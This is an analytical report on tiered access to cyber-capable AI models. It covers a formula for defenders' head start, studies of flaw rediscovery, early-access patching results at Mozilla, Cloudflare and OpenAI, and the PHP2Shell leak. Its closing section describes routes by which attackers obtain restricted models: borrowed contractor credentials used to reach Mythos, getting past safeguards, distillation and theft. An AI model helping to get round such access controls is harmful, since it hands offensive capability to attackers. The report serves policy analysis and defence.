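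Suppose three applicants want help with the document program from the earlier example, which crashes when a file name is too long. An analyst at a hospital has received a suspicious document and wants to know what it does. A freelance bug hunter has found the crash on her own computer and wants to prove it is dangerous. A penetration-testing firm has a contract to find out whether the flaw would let someone into the hospital's network.

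The hospital analyst needs her employer to apply. Anthropic accepts one application per organization, from an owner or administrator. OpenAI lets an employee start the application, but an administrator has to submit it. The hospital would most likely get Anthropic's Defense Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, which both cover malware analysis and incident response. She could then analyze the document with Mythos or with one of the OpenAI models that refuse fewer requests from Blue users.

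Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days. This is much faster than the weeks or months companies expected to wait for export licenses in 2016, but still slow for a hospital with an intruder on its network, so a hospital would do better to apply before it needs help. It would also help to check which subscription it has, because on Anthropic's Team plan the approval applies to every user, including people who do no security work.

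The hospital may be able to afford access. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access over six months to groups that include operators of critical infrastructure, a term that usually covers hospitals. But some logs and documents the analyst wants to examine may contain patient information, so the hospital has to settle the question of data retention first.

The freelance bug hunter can apply to both programs in her own name. At Anthropic she needs an identity document, a paid plan and a description of her work. Defense Access covers bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure she does independently, but not work for a client. She can use Mythos to study the crash and check whether the flaw is real. At OpenAI she also needs a physical security key, and she gets access to Blue.

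Neither Anthropic's program nor OpenAI's offers an independent researcher much help with developing an exploit. Anthropic lists exploit development under Red Team Access, and OpenAI lists proof-of-concept exploits under Red. Both tiers are for organizations, although OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals. Anthropic's boundary is somewhat unclear, because Defense Access includes "vulnerability triage and validation", and validating a flaw can require a simple exploit. The sample scheme in *Asymmetry by Design* would let independent researchers get proof-of-concept exploits.

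This is a loss, because a working demonstration helps a report a lot. The bug hunter can still write the exploit herself, as researchers have always done. She might also set up a company and apply for Red Team Access with a recent CVE credit in the company's name. The credit would meet one of Anthropic's requirements, but she would also need company-controlled devices and background checks, which is a lot for one person to arrange.

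The penetration-testing firm can get the most help, but it has to pass more checks. At OpenAI, it would apply for Red, which includes GPT-5.6 Cyber, and perhaps for separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI permits tests of other people's systems with explicit authorization, but it bars members from using Daybreak in customer-facing work. Firms that want to use the models for customers can apply to the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which OpenAI describes in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

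At Anthropic, the firm would apply for Red Team Access, citing, for example, its testing accreditation. It probably wouldn't need Specialized Access, because it is testing a document server at one hospital and Anthropic intends Specialized Access for testing systems that much of society depends on. Anthropic aims to decide in two weeks but warns that high demand is causing delays. While it waits, the firm gets Defense Access if it qualifies.

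Red Team Access covers only the firm's own systems, so the firm also needs approval for a managed service, which takes about another week. After that, its testers can use Mythos to build an exploit from the overlong file name and try it on the hospital's network. The hospital receives their finished report but can't query the model or see its raw output.

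## When does a head start help defenders?

Restricting an AI model to selected defenders gives them a head start, which helps only if they remove flaws before attackers get a comparable model. A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much the head start helps. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates.

### A model of the head start

Suppose defenders get a capability H days before attackers, and that it can reveal N flaws in the software they protect. Each flaw takes T days to remove, which includes finding it, verifying it, writing a patch and installing the patch. T varies from flaw to flaw. Attackers would find a share r of the N flaws once they catch up. The number they could use on that day is

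N × r × P(T > H)

where P(T > H) is the probability that removing a flaw takes longer than the head start lasts.

Let N be 1,000 and r be 0.2, so attackers would find 200 of the flaws. Let T follow an exponential distribution with a median of 90 days, so defenders remove half the flaws in the first 90 days, half of the rest in the next 90, and so on.

With no head start, attackers can use all 200. A 180-day head start allows two halvings and leaves 50. If the capability leaks to attackers on day 30, about 159 are left, so defenders lose most of what they would have gained. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate a lag of about eight months for open-weight models, which would leave about 31.

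| Head start | Flaws left if the median is 90 days | Flaws left if the median is 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
| 30 days | 159 | 126 |
| 90 days | 100 | 50 |
| 180 days | 50 | 13 |

Halving the time it takes to remove a flaw has the same effect on this count as doubling the head start. Defenders who work twice as fast get down to 50 flaws in 90 days instead of 180. Those 50 flaws then stay open for another 65 days on average, compared with 130 for the slower defenders. Faster defenders also lose less if the capability leaks early. Even with no head start, working twice as fast would halve the time attackers have to use each flaw.

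Defenders also have more control over T than over H. A hospital can test patches faster or schedule more maintenance, but it can't stop a rival developer from publishing a similar model. Extending the head start brings smaller and smaller gains. In the slower case, defenders remove 100 of the flaws attackers would find during the first 90 days, 50 during the next 90, and 25 during the 90 after that.

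### Patches, new code, old devices and theft

Once a patch is published, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program and work out what the patch repaired. The formula leaves this out, because it treats a flaw as secret until every user has installed the patch. Attackers may not need the restricted AI model for this, so they could start before the head start ends. On day 180, defenders still have 250 of the original 1,000 flaws to deal with. If half of these have a published patch that users haven't installed, and attackers work out all of them, attackers can use those 125 plus a fifth of the other 125, for a total of 150 flaws instead of the 50 the formula gives.

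Developers also keep adding flaws as they write new code. Suppose they add one a day and defenders start on each immediately, working at the same pace as before. By day 180 about 97 of the new flaws would still be open, and attackers would find about 19 of them, which raises the total from 50 to 69. The total would never fall below about 26, however long the head start.

Some devices never get updates. If a tenth of the flaws are in such devices, the 180-day head start leaves 65 usable flaws, and even an endless one leaves 20. The exponential distribution is too optimistic here because it implies that every flaw is eventually fixed.

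A thief might also steal the defenders' findings, which could be worse than stealing the AI model. An attacker who gets the model on day 30 still has to search for flaws and finds only a fifth of them, whereas one who gets a list of unrepaired flaws doesn't have to search. In the worst case, where defenders have already found everything, the list on day 30 would give the attacker 794 usable flaws, compared with 159 from searching with the model.

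A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) notes that of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, only one had already turned up in someone else's attacks and been patched. The paper warns against inferring a general rate from five cases.

### How often two parties find the same flaw

The share r is hard to measure because attackers don't report what they find. Researchers have instead measured how often two parties independently find the same flaw, which they call rediscovery or collision. The two best-known estimates date from 2017, before AI models were good at finding flaws.

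The lower one comes from Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study published by RAND, an American research organization. It analyzed 207 exploits that a private group, which it calls BUSBY, had collected between 2002 and 2016. The group served as a stand-in for a state's hackers. The study measured what share of the group's secret flaws someone else had found and made public within a given period. The median share was 0.87 percent in 90 days and 5.7 percent in a year. Over the full 14 years, the share was 40 percent. A flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, although a quarter became public within about a year and a half.

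Herr and colleagues got a higher figure from public records. They examined 2,679 vulnerabilities, mostly of high or critical severity, and counted those that at least two parties had reported. The rate was 12.7 percent overall and ranged from 3.5 percent for the encryption library OpenSSL to 21.9 percent for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original report.

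An earlier version of their paper estimated that 15 to 20 percent of vulnerabilities in Android, Chrome and Firefox were rediscovered within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. The revised version removed repeat reports from the same person and duplicates generated by Google's own testing software. The records also miss some real rediscoveries. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's list credits only one.

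The two studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. RAND studied flaws held by a group that wanted to keep them secret, and many were probably hard to find. Herr and colleagues studied products that many people search for flaws to earn rewards, and they could count a second report of a flaw only if it came before the patch. Neither study measured what attackers knew. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about RAND's figures, which measure how often flaws became public, while critics of government secrecy worry that adversaries will find them.

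The two results, as rough values for r, give very different numbers of usable flaws. RAND's yearly rate would leave 57 with no head start and 14 after a 180-day head start. The rate from Herr and colleagues would leave 127 and 32.

AI has probably raised the rate since then. Willy Tarreau, who works on Linux security reports, wrote in a comment that Willison (2026) republished that the Linux security list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, most of them correct. He said duplicate reports, which had never happened before, now came in daily. Another maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, said different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days needed to merge a fix (greg k-h, 2026).

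Linux kernel documentation now tells people to treat any bug they find with AI help as public, because several researchers often find the same one on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that these bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware. The maintainers haven't published how often this happens, and they see only what people choose to report. But if they are right, a head start on these bugs lasts only days.

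### Testing rediscovery with AI models

Two experiments in 2026 tested rediscovery directly. For *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) collected 95 vulnerabilities that their company, AISLE, had found in open-source software using its own systems. They gave ten cheap AI models the files containing each flaw, without saying what was wrong, and let every model try four times. A finding counted only if it identified the same code, cause, conditions for an attack and impact. The best model found 65 of the 95, an open-weight model found 62, and all ten together found 85.

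David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, found much lower success rates. They chose six flaws that Anthropic had linked to Mythos or that public evidence strongly suggested Mythos had found. Three other AI models, again given the right files, each tried three times to find each flaw. Together they succeeded in 6 of 54 attempts. GPT-5.5 found two of the six flaws, Claude found one and Kimi K2 found none. The Claude result may understate what newer models could do, because the paper calls the model Opus 4.7 but lists an identifier from May 2025.

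The kinds of flaws tested probably explain much of the difference. More than half of AISLE's flaws were in web software written in JavaScript or PHP. Of its 45 flaws in C, the language of much operating-system code, the typical model found only 14. All six Mythos flaws were in this kind of systems software. The one GPT-5.5 found every time was a missing length check in the FreeBSD operating system, much like the mistake in the hospital program. The models never found the Linux flaw, which required tracing how separate parts of the system handled the same data.

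AISLE's test may also exaggerate the overlap, because the company's own systems had originally found the flaws and the test used a scanner based on its earlier work. Both experiments also specified which files the models should read, so they don't measure how often an attacker searching a whole program would find the same flaw. They are more informative about an attacker who has seen a patch, since a patch also shows which file to examine.

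A head start helps defenders most with flaws that only the restricted AI model can find, because attackers may already have the tools to find easier ones. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that generally available models can find real flaws in operating systems, firmware and web applications if people guide them through several structured steps.

Attackers don't exploit every flaw that is found. The security company VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, according to The Next Web. That was about the same as the rate for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. The true figure is probably higher, because some attacks go unnoticed. Still, r = 0.2 is best read as the share attackers could exploit if they tried, rather than the share they would exploit.

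### What happens when both sides get better

The head-start formula describes one moment, when attackers catch up. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens as both sides put more effort into finding flaws. Their measure of effort, A for the attacker and D for the defender, is the number of flaws each side can expect to find. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is

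min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The number of zero-days an attacker gets is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. If there are 1,000 flaws and each side finds 100, the attacker gets 90 zero-days. If each finds 500, the attacker gets 250. If each finds 900, the number falls to 90, and if the defender finds every flaw, it falls to zero. More effort on both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

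They treat better tools for finding flaws as an increase in effort on both sides. In those terms, a head start can let defenders skip the stage at which attackers have the most zero-days. If defenders go from finding 100 flaws to finding 900 while attackers still find 100, attackers have only 10 zero-days. When attackers later find 900 too, they have 90. The two sides never reach the point where each finds 500 flaws and attackers have 250 zero-days.

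For this argument, Garfinkel and Dafoe explicitly assume that nobody adds new flaws during the period and that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated. They think attackers and defenders may find more of the same flaws when they use automated tools than when people do the searching, which would favor defenders. They expect defenders to win clearly in the long run if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

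Their formula also assumes that attackers can't use a flaw once the defender has found it. This greatly overstates the protection of a hospital still waiting to install a patch. According to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, developer Greg Dahlman argued in 2026 that AI had made flaws far easier to find and report without speeding up repairs to match. If so, defenders could find 900 flaws and still have most of them unrepaired when attackers arrive.

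Garfinkel and Dafoe also discuss an older objection from the security researcher Eric Rescorla. He argued that attackers are unlikely to rediscover the flaws defenders find, so finding and fixing them does little to stop attackers from acquiring zero-days. RAND's low collision rate supported his argument, and Ablon noted that it might mean flaws are so plentiful that removing one gives only modest protection. A low r favors defenders in the head-start formula, but it could also mean that attackers are finding other flaws that defenders never reached. The duplicate reports from Linux weaken Rescorla's objection, at least for flaws that AI finds easily.

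### Which knowledge helps defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, developed a framework for deciding when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. The answer depends on whether each side would get the knowledge without publication and whether it could use the knowledge. For defenders, it also depends on how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

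By these tests, disclosing a software flaw often favors defense, at least after the maker has had time to prepare a patch. Attackers may well find the flaw themselves, and a patch usually removes it completely and can reach users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with master-key locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system. An old medical device that the hospital can't update is more like those locks than like a web browser, because a patch can't reach it.

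They warned AI researchers not to assume that what works for software flaws would work for AI. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, and nobody can patch those. An AI model that hacks is a mixed case, because defenders can patch the individual flaws it finds but not its general ability to find more.

Their framework also implies that H differs between attackers. The people who gain most from a publication are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A state agency with its own experts may need little help from a new AI model, so withholding the model gives defenders little extra time against that agency. A criminal group with modest skills may have to wait until someone releases a comparable model. If that model can carry out the whole attack, even a novice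 could use it.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. AI developers can make a similar excuse, that their own release makes little difference when a rival's model is a month away, but if they all reason this way, defenders lose their head start.

Software flaws are only part of the contest between attackers and defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine reasons why attackers might have the advantage and nine why defenders might. Attackers can choose when to strike and need only one success, while defenders face more bureaucracy and must keep their systems reliable. But defenders outnumber attackers, control their own networks and can watch what happens on them. Lohn considered how AI might change each of these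 factors and found no single answer to which side would gain.

The head-start formula covers even less of the contest between attackers and defenders than its result might suggest, because it applies only to breaches that start with a software vulnerability. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* puts these at about 31 percent of all breaches. A hospital that installed every patch on the day it came out would still face intruders who log in with a stolen password.

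## What have defenders achieved with early access?

Defenders with early access to cyber-capable AI models have found many thousands of software flaws but fixed far fewer. Mozilla, which repairs its own code and sends updates straight to Firefox users, fixed hundreds within weeks. Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, have fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Nobody has yet shown that this work has reduced break-ins.

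### Two counts from Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated May 22, gives two separate sets of results. The first comes from about 50 partner organizations, which ran Mythos Preview, the original version of Mythos, on their own software. In a month they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Anthropic didn't say how many of these flaws the partners had fixed. It also withheld most details because they would help attackers, so outsiders can't check the total.

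The second set comes from Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scan produced 23,019 suspected flaws, and the model rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6 percent) as real flaws and 1,094 (62.4 percent) as both real and at least high in severity. The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but it overrated the severity of about three in ten of the real ones.

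Anthropic estimated from these rates that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The estimate applies the rates for checked candidates to the unchecked ones, so it may be too high if the reviewers started with the most convincing candidates.

By the same date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to dashboard figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list. Some news reports confused these figures with the partners' results. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* attributed the partners' 10,000 flaws to the open-source scan and said that only 97 had patches, which implies a repair rate below 1 percent. The correct rate is 6 percent, because maintainers had been told about only 1,596 flaws.

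### From candidate to installed fix

Anthropic has kept updating its dashboard. On November 2, Anthropic (2026) reported these totals for its open-source work, which now cover several Claude models:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 (1,862 after a check, 3,225 directly) |
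| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Installed by users | Unknown |

Anthropic had reported about one in seven candidates to a maintainer, and about one in eight of those reports had led to a patch.

The first drop happens before maintainers hear anything. Anthropic says that human review limits the pace, and that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report many confirmed bugs. The gap between 6,009 confirmed findings and 1,862 checked reports overstates this backlog, because the confirmed findings include duplicates of known bugs and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. But the backlog is still a problem, because software is no safer when Anthropic knows about a flaw and the maintainer doesn't.

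The second drop has left a growing number of flaws unrepaired. Between May and November, reports rose by about 3,500 and patches by about 530, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch went from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. The true number of unrepaired flaws is probably somewhat lower, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some of the direct reports are false alarms that need no patch. Many of the reports were also recent, so maintainers had had little time to act on them.

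Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it leaves out the slow cases.

Some maintainers may also have received more than one report of the same bug. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the November total of reports was lower than October's because the company discovered that many reported flaws duplicated its other findings.

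The 629 patches still have to reach users, which can take several steps. Suppose the hospital's document program relies on an open-source library to read images. When the library's maintainers publish a patch, the program's maker has to release a new version that includes it, and then the hospital has to install that version. Anthropic warns that its patch count doesn't show whether users have installed the fixes, and it publishes no figures on installation.

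### How Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release

Mozilla's work on Firefox is the best evidence that early access can lead to repairs. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla had found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla's earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, according to the announcement quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026).

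Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the increase equally to the new model and to better methods. Mozilla's engineers built a harness, software that directs a model through a task, around their existing testing tools. Its prompt stated that a particular file contained a bug and instructed the model to find the bug and build a test that triggered it. Running the test exposed many false alarms before an engineer had to read them. The engineers then connected the harness to their normal process for removing duplicates, ranking bugs and shipping fixes.

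They had already done much of this with Opus 4.6, and found serious bugs, before they got Mythos. Once the whole process worked, switching models was easy. An organization that received Mythos without such a process would probably have found fewer flaws and fixed even fewer.

Mozilla also had enough people to fix the bugs. More than 100 contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

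Of the 271 flaws, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that visiting a web page could be enough to trigger the flaw. It doesn't mean that an attacker could take over the computer with it, because Firefox runs websites in a sandbox and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to find out which flaws are usable. It assumes that certain memory errors are dangerous and spends the time fixing them. This is a sensible policy for a defender, but it means that nobody knows how many of the 271 would have helped an attacker.

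The engineers also saw that an earlier design change had stopped a whole family of attacks, including ones no person had thought of yet. Researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with shared templates that Firefox's privileged code relied on, and Mozilla had responded by making those templates unchangeable. The harness's logs recorded many attempts by the models to use the same route, all of which failed.

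### What Cloudflare and OpenAI found

Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, tested Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its own code repositories. According to Anthropic's update, Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and considered the false alarm rate better than that of human testers.

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) compares Mythos with other leading models, which found "a fair number" of the same bugs in the same harness. But the other models tended to describe a bug without establishing whether anyone could exploit it. Mythos could combine several minor bugs into one serious attack and write a working demonstration, which saved Cloudflare's staff time when they checked its findings.

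Cloudflare still needed an elaborate process. It typically ran about 50 agents at once, each looking for one kind of flaw in one area. A separate agent then tried to disprove each finding, and others checked whether an attacker could reach the flaw from outside. When Cloudflare let the model write patches, a few of the patches fixed the original bug but broke something else.

OpenAI's results cover more products but include fewer figures for repairs. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber flagged hundreds of issues in the Linux kernel, the operating system's core, which has more than 30 million lines of code. The model proved some of them by producing 24 exploits that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine and 8 demonstrations that leak information about the kernel's memory. OpenAI did not say how many of the Linux flaws had patches. In August, OpenAI's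 *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) added that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 privilege-escalation flaws in a popular kernel, which OpenAI didn't name because disclosure was still under way.

OpenAI's researchers found five exploitable flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Three were found and fixed within days of being introduced. Fixing flaws that early is especially valuable because it leaves attackers little time to exploit them, and the fix may arrive before most users have the faulty code.

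OpenAI's Firefox result comes closest to showing that a fix disabled working exploits people already had. During a safety evaluation, GPT-5.5 found a flaw in the part of Firefox that runs WebAssembly, a format for fast programs on web pages. Mozilla patched it two days before the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. Five of the six registered Firefox entries then withdrew, which OpenAI attributes to the patch, and nobody exploited Firefox at the contest. If OpenAI is right, several teams had been relying on the same flaw, and criminals could have found it too. But GPT-5.5 is a general model, so the result doesn't show that defenders needed a restricted one.

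### The load on maintainers

Repairing open-source software often depends on a handful of people. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94 percent of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90 percent of the code added in a year. These developers now receive far more reports of flaws, some of them plausible but wrong. A person with a model can produce such a report in minutes, while the maintainer may need hours to rule it out. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

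If Anthropic slows its reporting as requested, maintainers will have time to write good patches, but they will also remain unaware for longer of flaws that attackers may find independently. Sending a proposed patch with each report is better if the patch works.

In Patch the Planet, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits help software maintainers find and fix security flaws. Their engineers first ask maintainers what help they want. The engineers then check every finding, remove duplicates and write patches and tests, while the maintainers decide what to accept. By June 22 the engineers had worked on 19 projects, found hundreds of issues and merged dozens of patches. This work is slower than finding flaws, because skilled people still have to check each one, but it adds labor that maintainers lack.

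Anthropic is funding Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that helps maintainers process reports. OpenAI gives participating projects subscriptions and usage credits. The credits help maintainers run models but don't pay for the time they spend reviewing the output.

Companies that fix their own code have moved faster. Anthropic says customers used Claude Security, a scanning and patching tool based on a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic says these companies were faster largely because they didn't have to go through coordinated disclosure with volunteers.

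OpenAI reports much larger numbers for its tool, Codex Security. Between March and June, people marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and automatic checks classified over 500,000 as fixed. The smaller number is safer to rely on because an automatic check could count a finding as fixed when someone rewrote the code for another reason. Also, not every finding is a flaw an attacker could use.

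On June 2, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic responded to the bottleneck by promising to shift its support steadily from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patches. It also added about 150 organizations to the project, including some in power, water and healthcare.

### Gold Eagle

The US government has tried to organize the work of finding and fixing software flaws through a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. President Trump ordered its creation in June 2026, and the White House (2026) launched it in July with the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department. It is meant to stop many teams from scanning the same software, decide which flaws matter most and pass fixes on to those who need them.

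Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, a coordination platform that the government runs with Carnegie Mellon University, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In August CISA added a tool that identifies duplicate reports and helps with validation (Jamison 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Duplicates waste a lot of maintainers' time, so the tool could help even if Gold Eagle does little else.

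The program's effect on repairs is harder to see. The White House promised coordination "at a speed and scale never seen before", but the launch statement did not include the number of flaws received or fixed. It also said the program would use existing authorities and resources, which suggests little new money for the people who write patches. The experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations decide what to patch first.

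Before Gold Eagle launched, the Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard had already set up programs, called Akrites and Athena, to coordinate the handling of flaws in open-source software. Unless the three clearinghouses share what they receive, they could create the duplication they were supposed to prevent. Companies also worry about being sued over the information they share. When Gold Eagle launched, the law that protects them was due to expire at the end of September.

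### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, defenders lost their head start on two flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. Security researchers had found the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, in audits with OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The flaws let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Because they were in PHP itself, they affected sites built with WordPress, Drupal and many other systems.

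The researchers reported the flaws privately, but technical details leaked before the patches were ready. The first attempts to exploit the flaws came on October 17, four days before PHP released its fixes (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026). The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). This was disruptive, but it protected servers before a patch was available.

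PHP released emergency versions on October 21, which set off mass patching worldwide (Kerner 2026, *PHP2Shell explained*). Attackers also became more active. The security company OffSeq runs decoy servers that record what attackers send. Its *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes 48 hours of attempts from nine internet addresses, beginning about 16 hours before the patch. One address sent 269 requests, apparently trying different sizes of input to find one that worked. The decoys only imitate a vulnerable server, so they could not show whether an attack would have succeeded.

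Reports of "mass activity" after the release don't mean mass break-ins. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) found that reports available on the evening of October 21 did not establish how many attacks had succeeded. By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

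Several things could explain why the damage looked limited. Site owners may have patched or closed their servers quickly enough, or the exploits may have been too unreliable to use widely. Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed, since an intruder who wants to keep access to a server has reason to stay hidden.

The danger continued after the emergency release. The flaws affect PHP versions back to 5.4, from 2012, but PHP released new versions only for the 8.2 to 8.5 series. OffSeq lists source-code fixes for three older series, which someone has to build and install, but none for versions before 7.4. In *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, published on October 26, Fadilpašić (2026) reported another flaw that could let attackers run code and that would not get an emergency patch.

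Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar text, saw little new in the episode. She compared it to earlier disclosures that many organizations had to coordinate, beginning with the 2008 disclosure of a flaw Dan Kaminsky had found in the internet's address system. AI helped researchers find the PHP flaws, but the leak and the old servers were familiar problems that better access to models would not have solved.

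### Objections to the companies' figures

In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public record of its findings about three weeks after the record launched. He found only 27 fixed flaws listed, although Anthropic had mentioned 88 advisories. Ten undisclosed findings had passed Anthropic's own 90-day deadline. Garrity also objected that Anthropic published severity ratings without the measurements behind them, so nobody could tell why the model's ratings ran high.

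Anthropic has since answered part of this criticism. By November, its dashboard listed far more flaws by name, including the FreeBSD flaw that Garrity had noticed was missing. The ratings are still published without the measurements behind them.

Garrity calculated that reporting all the candidates at the initial pace would take about 2.4 years, during which other people would find many of the same flaws. That estimate now looks optimistic, because the number of unreported candidates rose from about 21,000 in May to about 33,000 in November. He also found cases in which the patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report. In one, AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

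A broader objection is that companies choose which successes to publish. Anthropic selected the partners and pays the firms that check its findings, and OpenAI reports the products in which its models did well. The objection is strongest against the count of 10,000 flaws found by the partners, which comes without a breakdown or a list. It is weaker against Mozilla's results, because Mozilla shipped its fixes in public code and opened a sample of its bug reports early so others could judge them.

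Counting public CVE entries would also be an unfair test. Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs in Firefox 150 under three entries, so a count of entries would miss nearly all of those bugs.

Critics also argue that cheaper models can find the same flaws, as AISLE's experiment suggested. The companies concede much of this. Anthropic says that public models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones, and Cloudflare and Mozilla both found real bugs with other models. But the companies say Mythos is better at proving that a flaw matters. This is an advantage when human attention is scarce, though a smaller one than one would guess from the headline counts. If repair is the bottleneck, a model could help a lot by producing convincing demonstrations and sound patches, but may add little by finding twice as many flaws.

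### Whether anyone is safer

A real defensive advantage would mean fewer successful intrusions, or less time between discovering a flaw and installing its fix. Anthropic, Mozilla, Cloudflare and OpenAI give no measurements of either in their accounts of this work. Anthropic does describe a partner bank that used Mythos to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but that is one case and did not involve a software flaw.

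The closest thing to a measurement comes from Brinqa, which sells vulnerability management software. Its monthly analyses since April describe "record discovery, flat exploitation". Exploitation could appear flat because defenders are fixing flaws before attackers reach them, but the figures can't rule out that attackers don't yet have comparable models, prefer stolen passwords, or haven't been caught.

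*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research organization CSIS, finds that the strongest results for AI defense still come from controlled or pilot settings. It warns that attackers may move faster than defenders' older processes during the transition. Cloudflare doubts that faster patching alone is enough. Some security teams now aim to install a patch within two hours of a flaw's publication, but a team whose tests take a day can meet that target only by skipping them. Cloudflare recommends designs that limit the damage from unpatched flaws. It sells such protection, but Mozilla's experience with its sandbox supports the advice.

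Researchers could get better evidence from Project Glasswing, which admitted about 50 organizations in April and about 150 more in June. They could compare how quickly the two groups removed flaws in the weeks between. The groups differ in size and industry, and serious intrusions are probably too rare to compare over so short a period, but repair times would still be informative.

Anthropic's ledger could help researchers count how many of its listed flaws were exploited before a patch existed, and how many were exploited afterwards against people who had not installed it. For each finding, the company publishes a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone check the details later. As the details become public, researchers can compare the discovery and patch dates with records of attacks.

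## How does restricted capability reach attackers?

The most reliable way for attackers to get a restricted capability is to wait for someone to publish a comparable model. On recent cyber tests, the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Attackers who don't want to wait can misuse an approved account, get past the safeguards on a public model, train their own model on a stronger one's answers, or steal the stronger model.

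### Borrowed logins and insiders

The best-known case of unauthorized access involved Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one of them worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic, and the group used that person's credentials.

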